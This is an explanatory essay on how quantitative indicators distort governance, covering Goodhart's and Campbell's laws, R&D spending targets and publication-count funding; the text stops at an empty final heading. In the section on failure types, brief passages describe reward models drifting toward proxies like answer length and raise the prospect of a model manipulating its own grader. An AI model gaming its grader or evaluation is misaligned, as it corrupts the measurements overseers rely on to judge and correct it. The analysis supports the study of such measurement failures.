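# How quantitative indicators of AI progress shape and distort AI governance

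## What an indicator is and how a rule changes it

Quantitative indicators of AI progress are numbers that represent how capable AI has become or how quickly it is improving. Examples are the amount of computation used to build a system, its score on a standard test, a curve of such scores over time, and a country's yearly count of AI papers. AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how companies build, sell and use AI. Nobody can observe capability or danger directly, so officials base rules on numbers that usually rise and fall with them.

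Rules based on an indicator then affect its value. A company that would take on new duties above a certain value has a reason to stay below it, and a ministry that has promised to reach a value has a reason to look for more things to count. Economists and social scientists described this problem in banking, schools and police departments in the 1970s, and most of the terms used to discuss it still come from their work.

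### How developers make and measure AI models

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer, meaning a company or institute that trains models, sets those numbers in stages. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as answering a question or repairing a program. A grader, which may be a person, an automatic check or a second model, scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Customers then use the finished model. Running it also takes computation, and the same model often gives better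 answers when it uses more computation on each one.

Engineers call this computation "compute" and count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making a model. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. This total measures an input, and two developers who use the same compute can end up with quite different models because their algorithmic efficiency differs. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability.

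A benchmark comes closer to measuring the result. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems and the share a model solves. The tasks are still a sample, so an employer who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job learns only how it did on those problems.

### Indicators, targets and thresholds

*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that stands in for something people cannot measure directly. It notes that many people also use the word loosely for any data on social conditions. The strict sense is more useful because it separates the number from what it stands for. A target is a value of an indicator that someone has promised to reach or is paid to reach. A threshold is a value at which a legal duty or a company commitment takes effect.

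Indicators serve four purposes in policy. They can trigger a duty, as when a law obliges developers to test and report on any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute. They can set a goal, as when a government promises to spend a certain share of national income on research. They can rank competing countries, universities or models. And they can support a forecast or an argument. Godin's *Taking Statistics (More) Seriously* traces this last use to the early counts of scientists, which scientists cited as proof that the public gave them too little support.

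One number often serves several of these purposes, which sometimes conflict. Godin describes how budget offices wanted a figure for total national research spending to help them restrain it, while policy departments wanted the same figure to set targets for raising it. The purpose also determines whether people want a high or low score, since a ranking gives them a reason to score high and a threshold that brings duties gives them a reason to score low. When a number is used to support an argument, people are tempted to pick whichever one suits their case.

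Regulators have good reasons to want numbers. A number lets them compare cases that otherwise have little in common, lets outsiders check the result, and limits discretion. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) favoured admitting people strictly by score to social programmes with more applicants than places. He thought the gain in fairness would outweigh the disadvantages, and he observed that administrators resisted because they like to be free to make exceptions, even to rules they wrote themselves. An AI regulator without numbers would have to decide case by case which models look dangerous, and each developer would suspect that a rival had been treated more leniently. But a fixed number also binds the regulator in cases where the number is wrong.

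### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing over whether they could predict how much money households and firms would want to hold from incomes, prices and interest rates. The Bank asked him to find out for Britain, and he and his colleagues found an equation that fitted the data well. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that Bank officials wanted to abolish the direct controls that had held back bank lending almost continuously since 1939. The equation supported their case because, if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could keep money in check by moving interest rates alone. The authorities abolished the controls in 1971.

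The equation broke down within a couple of years. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper, fitted equations of this type to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and then predicted the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits and which the Bank had preferred as its main gauge, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten. In eight of those nine, the error was more than twice the standard error, which should happen only about one time in twenty if the equation is sound. The equation for narrow money, roughly cash and current accounts, had errors that large in only two quarters.

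The preferred measure, broad money, failed while the other held up, and *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) attributes this to how the reform changed banks' behaviour. Before the reform, the large London banks ran a cartel that had fixed the pattern of interest rates for decades, and ceilings on lending gave them no reason to compete for deposits. Nobody had experience of what banks would do without these restraints. When the reform removed both, the banks began to bid for large deposits, and their deposits grew rapidly. Some borrowers may even have found it profitable to take out a loan and redeposit it, which increased broad money without any increase in spending. Critics instead blamed lax monetary policy. Hacche's further tests somewhat favour Goodhart's explanation, since the growth of broad money became easier to account for once the equation included the interest rate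 on certificates of deposit, a form of large deposit for which banks had started to compete.

Goodhart noticed the same thing abroad, where equations for the demand for money performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and almost always worst for the measure that the central bank had chosen. He turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original warning that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. His evidence came from a few turbulent years, and he later found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on a footnote.

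The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is blunter than the original, in which Goodhart wrote that a relationship between quantities tends to break down under pressure. His case involved pressure but no cheating, since the banks that competed for deposits in 1972 were doing what the reform invited them to do. When the British finance minister set a target for broad money in 1986, The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that the statistic would become reliable because the target seemed too silly for anyone to heed.

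### Campbell's law

Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. His two "pessimistic laws", now together called Campbell's law, are that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it tracks. His examples were specific, but he described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

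Chicago residents trusted the census more than the vote count, although elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had based political decisions on the census. Some police departments were judged on their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved, and officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Drawing on work by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell also described burglars who got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. During President Nixon's campaign against crime, police forces relabelled offences by moving them into less serious categories, which changed only how the activity was classified.

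Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. They defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well indicate general learning when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value once the score becomes the aim. A developer that trains a model on a benchmark's own questions does much the same as the contractors.

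Changing the indicator does not necessarily help. When Soviet planners judged factories by the value of their output, factories stuck to a single product to avoid stopping to retool. A nail factory made its largest nails when judged by weight and its smallest when judged by number. Goodhart observed that a number stops predicting what it used to predict. Campbell's examples show a second kind of damage, because the Soviet economy also ended up with nails that nobody needed.

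### Four ways an indicator fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such cases by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, and note that several often occur together. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, so it accepts everything whose metric reaches a cut-off.

Regressional failure needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Anyone who picks high scores also picks lucky errors. Suppose that an exam score is a candidate's true ability plus random noise from luck, and that the noise has nothing to do with ability and averages zero. The expected ability of someone who scores s is then

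mean + k × (s − mean), where k = var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise)).

Here var is the variance, a measure of spread, and k is the slope of the line that best predicts ability from score. The formula is exact when ability and noise are both normally distributed. If ability averages 100 and both ability and noise have a variance of 100, then k is 0.5, and a candidate who scores 130 has an expected ability of 115. With a better exam, whose noise has a variance of 25, k rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 124. The spread of the candidates' ability matters as much as the quality of the exam. If only strong candidates take the noisier exam, with an average ability of 120 and a variance of 25, k falls to 0.2 and a score of 130 gives an expected ability of 122. For the same reason, a benchmark that easily separates weak models from strong ones may do little to help rank the best few.

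*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of failure to overcome, since the calculation above corrects for it and the higher scorer is still the better choice. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. When they are common enough, increasing the measure further can become useless for the goal or even harm it. It becomes useless, for example, if a clerk occasionally enters a random figure. A recorded score of 900 is then almost certainly an error, and the best estimate of that candidate's ability falls back to the average.

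Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which people learned what it meant. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a record that matches storm damage to its readings misleads in the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* likens this to extrapolation and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Regulators run this risk when they apply a rule based on one year's models to much larger ones.

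In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link. For example, an energy company might measure the wind in a valley, build many windmills there because of the readings, and find that the windmills have slowed the wind. The Bank of England's reform fits this pattern best, though it is also partly an extremal failure, because the data came only from years without competition. Causal failure can also happen in AI training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward model, an automatic grader that stands in for human judgement. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, the grader may learn to reward length, and further training then produces longer answers that are no better.

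Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example is from colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also call the story supposed, and the Texarkana contractors are a better-documented example. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases like these, in which the reward itself creates the motive, from cases in which someone already has a different goal and exploits the regulator's choice of metric. With AI, the second party may be a developer with money at stake or the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study adversarial failure because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their grader, and it cautioned that its results might no longer hold once models could.

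## How spending on research became a policy target

Governments used numbers to steer research long before they tried to steer AI that way. They have most often used research intensity, a country's total spending on research and development (R&D) divided by its gross domestic product (GDP). Many governments have promised to raise research intensity to a stated value. What they have committed to depends on how statisticians calculate the figure, starting with the accounts of individual laboratories.

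### Surveys that nobody could compare

The first official counts came from the United States. In 1920 the National Research Council, a scientific body that advised the federal government, published a directory of about 300 industrial laboratories. *What is Science?* (Godin, 2007) traces these directories to a wartime service for exchanging scientific information. Officials later used them to compile statistics, for instance on how the Great Depression had affected industrial research. They were poorly suited to this because the council listed any firm that filled in the form and gave firms no definition of research.

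The surveys of the 1940s and 1950s were more careful, but each followed its own rules. Some counted only separate laboratories and others counted whole companies, while Canadian statisticians concentrated on big firms to get results sooner. R. N. Anthony, who ran an influential survey at Harvard Business School, estimated that differences in bookkeeping alone could change the figures by up to 20%. Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, also quotes K. Arnow of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research. Arnow doubted that shared definitions would be enough, since firms compiled their answers from whatever budgets, project reports and production records they had.

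The foundation took its solution from national accounting. It drew up a grid with those who paid for research on one side and those who carried it out on the other, which let statisticians add up a national total without counting the same dollar twice. The total for 1953 was $5.37 billion. The federal government paid for $2.81 billion of this, but its own laboratories did only $970 million worth of the work, because more than half of its money went to companies.

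### The Frascati Manual

The grid became an international standard through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects economic statistics. In June 1963 its national experts met at a villa in Frascati, Italy, and agreed on common rules drafted by the British economist Christopher Freeman, who had complained that most countries kept better statistics on poultry and eggs than on science. The first edition of the rules, which became known as the Frascati Manual, told statisticians to count work that broke new ground and leave out routine work, but it did not define research. The second edition added a definition in 1970.

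The seventh edition, *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015), defines R&D as creative and systematic work that people do to add to the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The definition covers basic research, which has no particular use in view, applied research, which has a practical aim, and experimental development, which turns knowledge into new or better products and processes. To count as R&D, an activity must meet all five of the manual's criteria. It must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, be uncertain in outcome or cost at the start, be planned and budgeted, and lead to results that other people can reproduce or use. For a company, "new" means new to its industry, so taking apart a rival's product to copy it is not R&D.

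Most of the difficult cases lie between development and ordinary business. The manual settles many of them one at a time.

| Activity | Counts as R&D | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Building and testing a model until it works | Making more copies to meet a temporary need |
| Pilot plants | Running the plant to collect engineering data | Running it as a normal commercial unit |
| Clinical trials | Phases 1 to 3, before approval of the drug | Phase 4, unless it brings a further scientific advance |
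| Blood tests | Special tests on patients who take a new drug | Routine tests for medical check-ups |
| Software | New operating systems, or better algorithms that use new techniques | Websites built with existing tools, routine debugging |
| Weather | New models for forecasting | Daily temperature records |

Large projects are harder to divide into R&D and other work. After a new fighter aircraft has passed its first flight tests, the manufacturer may need up to ten more airframes to fit it into an air defence system. Much of that work is experimental development, but some of it is not novel, and the trial batch that follows is production. If the trials reveal a fault, the work to fix it may be R&D again. The OECD leaves the exact dividing line to "engineering judgement", although a great deal of money can fall on either side. For a new kind of icebreaker or nuclear power station, it asks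 statisticians to count only the extra cost of the experimental features as R&D. Regulators face the same kind of problem when they try to sort a developer's computing power into research and other uses.

The rules also narrow what counts as science. Godin points out that they measure an activity, not the knowledge it produces, and that about two-thirds of the spending they capture is development. They leave out general data collection, scientific information services and routine testing, which in some countries make up more than a third of all scientific and technical work. Statisticians narrowed the count further by taking "systematic" to mean research done regularly, usually in a dedicated laboratory, so they often missed work such as an engineer at a small firm occasionally solving a new problem. Academic surveys have found that official figures undercount R&D in small and medium-sized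 firms by at least 30%.

### How 3% became the ideal

The OECD's measure of national R&D spending, gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), adds up what businesses, government bodies, universities and non-profit organisations spent on R&D inside the country, whoever paid for it. Statisticians start from the organisations that do the work because the money often passes through several others first. If a drug company hires a research contractor to run a trial, the contractor reports the trial as its own R&D and the drug company reports the payment separately as R&D it bought.

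This total is less precise than it looks. Business figures generally come from surveys, but many countries estimate university research with formulas and take government research from budget documents, which record what ministries intended to spend. In the 1970s the OECD studied its university data and found that some countries reported twice as much spending as others but similar numbers of research staff. It refused to publish the report. Later editions of the manual accepted the kind of estimates the report had rejected, because surveys cost more. Even recent series contain breaks. NCSES, the US statistical agency for science, warns in its notes to *GERD as a share of GDP, by selected region, country, or economy* (2025) that Japan's figures from 1996 onward may not match earlier ones.

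Statistics Canada's *The ongoing importance of gross domestic expenditures on research and development (GERD)* recommends using GERD to compare Canada with other countries. But in a passage that Godin quotes, the same agency said its estimates for each sector were accurate to within 5 to 15% and described GERD as a guide to trends. Canada's research intensity in 1999 was 1.84%. An error of up to 10% in either direction would mean the true value was between 1.66% and 2.02%, a range that could span several places in an international ranking.

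The OECD had modelled its categories on the national accounts so that governments could compare research spending with national product. Dividing research spending by national product lets people compare large countries with small ones. Companies had used a similar ratio since at least the 1930s, dividing research spending by sales to see how they stood against competitors. The National Science Foundation described this ratio as a loose guide for managers. In 1958 the economist E. Hoffmeyer coined the term "research-intensity" for industries where it was high.

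The first edition of the Frascati Manual gave the American ratio as 3% in its opening paragraphs, though the true figure at the time was 2.8%. According to Godin, the rounded number became the ideal that other member countries aspired to. The OECD, which was then campaigning for governments to set up science ministries, went on to publish the ratio and rank countries by it in successive statistical reports. Its publications explained the ratio's appeal by calling it "memorable" and noting that simplicity can be a virtue in politics.

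None of this established how much research a country needs. Freeman wrote in 1962 that counts of scientific staff were probably more reliable than spending figures. Three decades later, the OECD conceded that nobody had yet conclusively shown that R&D was essential for future growth, although most economists believed it was. The 3% figure gained its authority from American leadership and repetition, and it was already familiar when governments made it a formal goal.

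### The European, Canadian and UN goals

In the OECD working paper *Targeting R&D*, Sheehan and Wyckoff (2003) noted that many member countries had set targets for research spending as a share of GDP for at least 35 years. The targets had become more common, and heads of government now announced them at summits. The best known was set in Barcelona in March 2002, when European Union (EU) leaders agreed to raise research spending to 3% of GDP by 2010. In 2000 the EU had spent 1.9%, against 2.7% in the United States and 3% in Japan, according to *European efforts to close the innovation gap* (Times Higher Education, 2003).

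The leaders expected business to provide about two-thirds of the money, so meeting the target depended mostly on decisions they did not make. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)226* (2003), research spending would have to grow by 8% a year, with public spending rising by 6% and private spending by 9%. This roughly matches a simple calculation. Raising research spending from 1.9% to 3% of GDP in eight years requires its share of GDP to grow by 5.9% a year, so if the economy grows by 2% a year, spending has to grow by about 8%. The Commission called this ambitious but realistic, and reported that many countries had adopted national targets to match.

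In 2010 the EU spent just under 2% of GDP on research and development, well short of the 3% its leaders had promised. CORDIS's *Myopic focus on R&D spending will not achieve Barcelona target, says expert*, from the EU's research news service, describes a workshop in Brussels that examined Finland and Sweden, then the only two member countries above 3%. Both had passed 3% before the leaders made their promise. The leaders set the same target in their strategy for 2020, and the EU missed it again. Eurostat puts the 2023 figure at a little over 2.2%. Spending also varies widely within the EU. The latest figures in NCSES (2025) are 1.44% for Spain and 2.30% for the Netherlands, while Israel, outside the EU, spends 6.02%.

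In the early 2000s, Canada's government announced that the country would rank among the top five in the world for research performance by 2010, up from 15th in 1999. A ranking is harder to plan for than a fixed percentage, because a country can raise its spending and still fall behind others that raise theirs faster. Canada's research intensity rose slightly above 2% in the early 2000s and then fell, and in recent years it has been between about 1.7% and 1.9%, roughly where it started. Canada's current indicators for the UN's development goals list "No specific target" for *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development intensity*.

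The UN adopted the ratio as indicator 9.5.1 of its Sustainable Development Goals, which run to 2030. The goal is for countries to increase research spending "substantially", but it has no set value, so nobody can say exactly when a country has met it. *Research and development expenditure as a proportion of GDP*, from UNESCO, the UN agency that collects the data, justifies the indicator in one sentence, on the grounds that it directly measures the spending that the goal mentions. This is true only because the goal itself is now to increase spending. UNESCO warns that surveys are expensive, that many developing countries do not hold them regularly and that some leave out business. Where a country has no data, UNESCO uses the regional average to calculate regional and global figures.

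### What the ratio hides

Research intensity measures what a country spends on research. A government can raise it by increasing every scientist's salary by 10%, without getting any extra experiments, and a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to do the same work lowers it. The OECD acknowledges that results are hard to measure because they can take years to appear and often benefit people other than those who did the research. Officials who wanted to measure results began counting publications, which caused other problems.

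The ratio also changes when GDP does. If an economy shrinks by 5% while research spending stays the same, a ratio of 2% rises to 2.1%, so a recession can bring a government closer to its target. Accounting rules affect the ratio too. In 2008 the international standard for national accounts began to treat R&D as investment, which adds to GDP. If a country has a GDP of 100 and spends 3 on R&D, with businesses doing 2 of that, the new rule raises GDP to roughly 102 and lowers the ratio from 3% to 2.94%.

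A country's mix of industries has a much larger effect. Suppose that firms in countries A and B behave identically. In both, drug and electronics makers spend 21% of the value they add on research, and all other firms spend 1%. Leaving public research aside, a country's ratio is the average of these rates, weighted by each industry's share of GDP:

ratio = share of drugs and electronics × 21% + share of everything else × 1%.

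In country A, drugs and electronics make up 10% of GDP, so the ratio is 2.1% + 0.9% = 3.0%. In country B they make up 2%, so the ratio is 0.42% + 0.98% = 1.4%. Each firm in country B spends as much on research as its counterpart in country A, but a minister in country B who looks only at the ranking would conclude that the country's firms neglect research. If they all increased their research spending by half, the ratio would reach only 2.1%. To reach 3% without changing its mix of industries, country B would need its firms to spend more than twice as much as identical firms in country A.

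Real industries also differ in how much research they do. In 1963 Freeman and two colleagues found that a few, including aircraft, electronics and chemicals, accounted for over two-thirds of industrial R&D in every industrial country they studied, and for over nine-tenths in Britain and the United States. So a national R&D target is partly a target for having more of those industries. That may be a sensible aim, but it calls for different policies from persuading existing firms to do more research, and a country cannot tell from the ratio which of the two it needs. Sheehan and Wyckoff therefore studied the industrial profiles of countries with high or fast-rising ratios, and also worked out how many researchers the European goal would require.

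### Targets as commitments

Defenders of spending targets can value them as public commitments even if they doubt that the ratio measures scientific strength well. In its first paper on the 3% goal, in 2002, the European Commission wrote that research investment would gain momentum only if everyone involved, in the member states and at European level, committed to it. Research ministers can cite a shared number to finance ministers, and parliaments and journalists can check every year whether governments are keeping their word. A target is also useful to a government that does not know the right amount to spend but is fairly sure that it spends too little.

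The record gives this argument some support. In 2006 China's government set a goal of raising research spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2020, and the share rose from about 1.3% in 2005 to about 2.4% in 2020. Europe's share rose by only about 0.3 percentage points in more than two decades, and nobody can tell how much of that it would have gained without its target. Public pressure alone could do little to change company budgets, but the Chinese government had stronger means of influencing them, including tax.

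The OECD did more than anyone to make the ratio popular, but in the foreword to the 2015 manual it declines to advise on whether targets based on its statistics are appropriate. It cannot easily keep its statistics separate from policy, because many countries refer to the manual's definitions in their laws, including some rules on tax relief. The OECD says this use goes beyond the manual's purpose, yet it kept the core definition of R&D almost unchanged in 2015, partly to avoid disrupting those laws. The boundary between development and ordinary production, which once mattered mainly to statisticians, now affects how much tax some firms pay.

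### Chinese firms and the tax cut

The best evidence of how companies respond to a research spending target comes from a Chinese tax rule. From 2008, companies in China normally paid 25% of their profits in tax, but those the government certified as high-tech paid only 15%. Among other conditions, certification required R&D spending of at least 3% of sales for companies with sales above 200 million yuan, 4% for those with sales between 50 and 200 million, and 6% for smaller ones.

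A small increase in R&D spending could bring a large tax saving. For example, a company with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million might spend 8.7 million on R&D, or 2.9% of sales. If it spent 300,000 yuan more, it would reach 3% and save about 3 million in tax. Another 300,000 after that would bring no further saving under the rule.

Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how companies responded to the rule. Unusually few companies had spending ratios just below the required one, and many clustered just above it. Without the rule, the number of companies should change smoothly from one ratio to the next. Each size group clustered at its own required ratio of 3%, 4% or 6%, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to a habit of reporting round numbers. To measure the response,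 the economists used the parts of the distribution well away from the required ratio to estimate what it would have looked like without the rule.

A cluster shows that companies responded, but not whether they did more research or relabelled other costs. Relabelling was fairly easy to attempt because Chinese accounting rules placed R&D under administrative expenses, next to ordinary office costs. The economists found that other administrative expenses, as a share of sales, dropped abruptly at the required ratio. Moving office costs into the research column would produce this drop, while a company doing more research would have no obvious reason to cut its office costs at exactly that point.

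They built a model in which each company weighs the tax saving against the cost of doing research and the cost of misreporting, and used it to estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the drop in administrative expenses is visible in the data without the model. The other three-quarters or so of reported spending was real, and they estimated that doubling a company's real R&D would raise its productivity by 9%. If companies gave the same figures to the statistical office as to the tax office, some of the rise in China's research intensity in those years also came from relabelling.

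The economists also compared the rule with the more usual tax credit, which pays companies a little for every unit of R&D they report, including relabelled spending. In their simulations, the Chinese rule was more effective than the credit where relabelling was common, even though a fixed target might be expected to invite more cheating. Under the rule, a company gained nothing by relabelling more than it needed to qualify.

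## How publication and citation counts came to steer research funding

Governments had figures for research spending, but they also wanted to know what they got for the money. The most convenient evidence came from bibliometrics, which measures research by counting publications and citations. An American company had already collected the data to help scientists find papers.

### From search tool to impact factor

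A citation index lists, for each paper, the later papers that refer to it. A biologist who starts from a ten-year-old experiment can use it to find out who has since repeated, extended or disputed the result. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Institute for Scientific Information in Philadelphia, proposed such an index in 1955 and launched the Science Citation Index in the early 1960s. His company could not cover every journal and needed a way to choose. Garfield (2006), in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor*, recalled that a simple count of papers would have left out small journals that scientists cited heavily. He and his colleague Irving Sher therefore divided citations by papers:

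impact factor for year Y = citations in Y to items from the previous two years / number of articles and reviews from those two years.

In 2004 the medical journal JAMA received 18,648 citations to material it had published in 2002 and 2003. It published 751 articles and reviews in those two years, so its impact factor was 18,648 / 751 = 24.8.

The impact factor's numerator includes citations to editorials, letters and news stories, but its denominator does not include the items themselves. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, found that such items accounted for 5,067 of the citations in Nature's 2016 figure, about 7% of the total. When they removed the mismatch for all journals, the corrected figures still followed the official ones closely, so the mismatch matters mainly for a few journals with a lot of news and comment. However, Archambault and Larivière noted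 in their history of the measure that editors could raise their journals' ratings by changing the mix of documents they published. They also noted that the company chose the two-year window for convenience.

Using a journal's average to judge a single paper is a more serious problem. If one of ten papers receives 205 citations and the other nine receive 5 each, the journal's average is 25, five times the count for nine of the ten papers. Garfield observed that a fifth of articles may account for four-fifths of citations. He had expected librarians to use the figures to choose subscriptions and authors to use them to decide where to publish, and he warned that judging individuals by them had "inherent dangers".

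### Governments start to count

The US government began to publish counts of research output alongside its spending figures in 1973. The National Science Board wrote *Science Indicators 1972* (1973), a report to the president, to show the strengths and weaknesses of American science and help officials allocate money. The United States produced the largest share of papers in seven of the eight fields the report covered, and scientists cited American work most in every field except mathematics and systematic biology, where Britain led. The board cautioned that numbers could only supplement scientists' judgement. *Evaluative Bibliometrics* (Narin, 1976), a report for the National Science Foundation, set out how to use publication and citation counts in evaluation.

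European governments had mostly paid each university a single block grant based on what it had received before. From the 1980s, many replaced part of this grant with performance-based research funding, in which the state assesses completed research and uses the assessment to allocate some of the money. Britain started in 1986 with panels of experts. Spain paid salary bonuses from 1989 to scientists who published in prominent journals, and Australia put a count of publications directly into its funding formula.

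### What a paper was worth in Australia

Australian universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and the count entered the funding formula in 1995. The count covered books, chapters, refereed articles and refereed conference papers, and a paper in Nature earned the same as one in any other refereed journal. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that a refereed article, which counted as one unit, brought a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002. A book counted as five units.

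She sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into four groups by their average citations per paper and tracked the universities' share of world output in each. The shares were almost flat through the 1980s, except for a rise in the third group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000 they rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited. Hospitals, government laboratories and the national research organisation CSIRO, none of which had such a formula, showed no turning point at that time. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before.

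This is good evidence that universities responded to the formula, but weaker evidence that research got worse, since output in the best journals grew too. The claim about quality comes mainly from an earlier paper. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia's share of indexed papers rose by 25% in a decade while its ranking for citation impact fell from sixth to tenth among eleven rich countries. But the fall happened between 1988 and 1993, before any money depended on the count. Butler blamed a wider culture of evaluation in universities, which is harder to date than a funding formula.

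In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research both increased after it introduced performance-based funding, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. They also had trouble finding a decline when they reconstructed Butler's data. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked how they could differ so much. Neither analysis can show how Australian science would have developed without the formula. The claim that researchers published more in response to the formula has held up better than the claim that quality fell, which many later writers treated as settled.

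In 1999 the Australian government proposed to drop publications from its funding formula because they seemed to encourage volume at the expense of quality. The universities' association objected, and the government gave way. More than half the universities, mostly smaller ones, were earning an above-average share of their allocation through publications, which gave them a reason to defend the measure whether or not it was accurate. For one of them, that share exceeded 40%. Another university later complained that collecting and checking its list of publications cost more than the list earned, but most universities still wanted to keep the count.

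### Norway's two levels and the wider record

Norway tried to avoid Australia's problem when it linked funding to publications in the mid-2000s. Schneider describes in *Publications or Citations* how the country divided journals and book publishers into two levels. The upper level contains the leading outlets in each field, which together publish about a fifth of the world's papers, and a publication there earns more points. Institutions that write a paper together share its points, which removes the reward for adding authors.

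After Norway tied research funding to publication counts, its international output rose considerably, but its citation impact barely rose. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared the Norwegian and Australian systems in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* A published reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), argued that their evidence contradicted their preference for the Norwegian system. Norway had chosen its indicator to encourage more international publishing. Denmark copied it with few changes, although Danish research was already among the most cited in the world. The Technical University of Denmark complained that the model rewarded volume and said it would do better under a count of citations. Schneider found that the university would do better, but also that it already gained more from the existing model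 than any other Danish university.

Comparisons across countries suggest that performance-based research funding has modest effects. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019) compared countries that introduced such funding with those that did not, using data on 31 countries from 1996 to 2016, in *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?* The number of papers rose after a reform, but the gain faded within a few years. The share of papers in top journals hardly changed, while average citations per paper rose somewhat. All three economists worked for the Italian agency that runs such assessments. They date Australia's system to 2002, after the events that Butler described, so their results do not settle that dispute.

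### Cash for papers in China

Some schemes paid scientists directly. Turkey's research council has done so since 1993, according to *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019). In China, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying $25 per indexed paper around 1990. The university topped the national count of such papers seven years in a row, and others copied its policy.

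*Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examined 168 reward policies from 100 Chinese universities. Payments ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average payment for an article in Nature or Science rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, about five times a professor's average yearly salary. Most policies based the amount on the journal's impact factor or a ranking derived from it, and 118 of the 168 paid only the first author. Poorer universities paid more per paper than elite ones.

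One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal, each reporting new crystal structures, and collected more than half of the cash rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009. The papers need not have been fraudulent. The work was quick and the journal accepted it, so the professor had no financial reason to try anything slower. Universities noticed the problem and changed what they paid for. Zhejiang University raised its reward for papers in Nature and Science from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015 and cut its reward for papers in PLOS One, a large general journal, from $900 to nothing.

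It is unclear how much extra research China's payments for publications produced. The country's indexed papers rose from 13,134 in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013, but its research spending rose more than thirtyfold over the same period, and Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. They found that corrections to papers by Chinese scholars rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, far faster than the number of papers, although a correction can fix an honest mistake.

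In February 2020 China's education and science ministries reversed course and told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers and to stop tying promotion directly to counts of indexed papers or to impact factors. Assessors were to read a few representative works instead. The science ministry also wanted at least a third of those works to come from Chinese journals, which created a new target. The order ended the most visible payments, but universities still benefited from indexed papers because international rankings counted them.

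### The h-index and Italian professors

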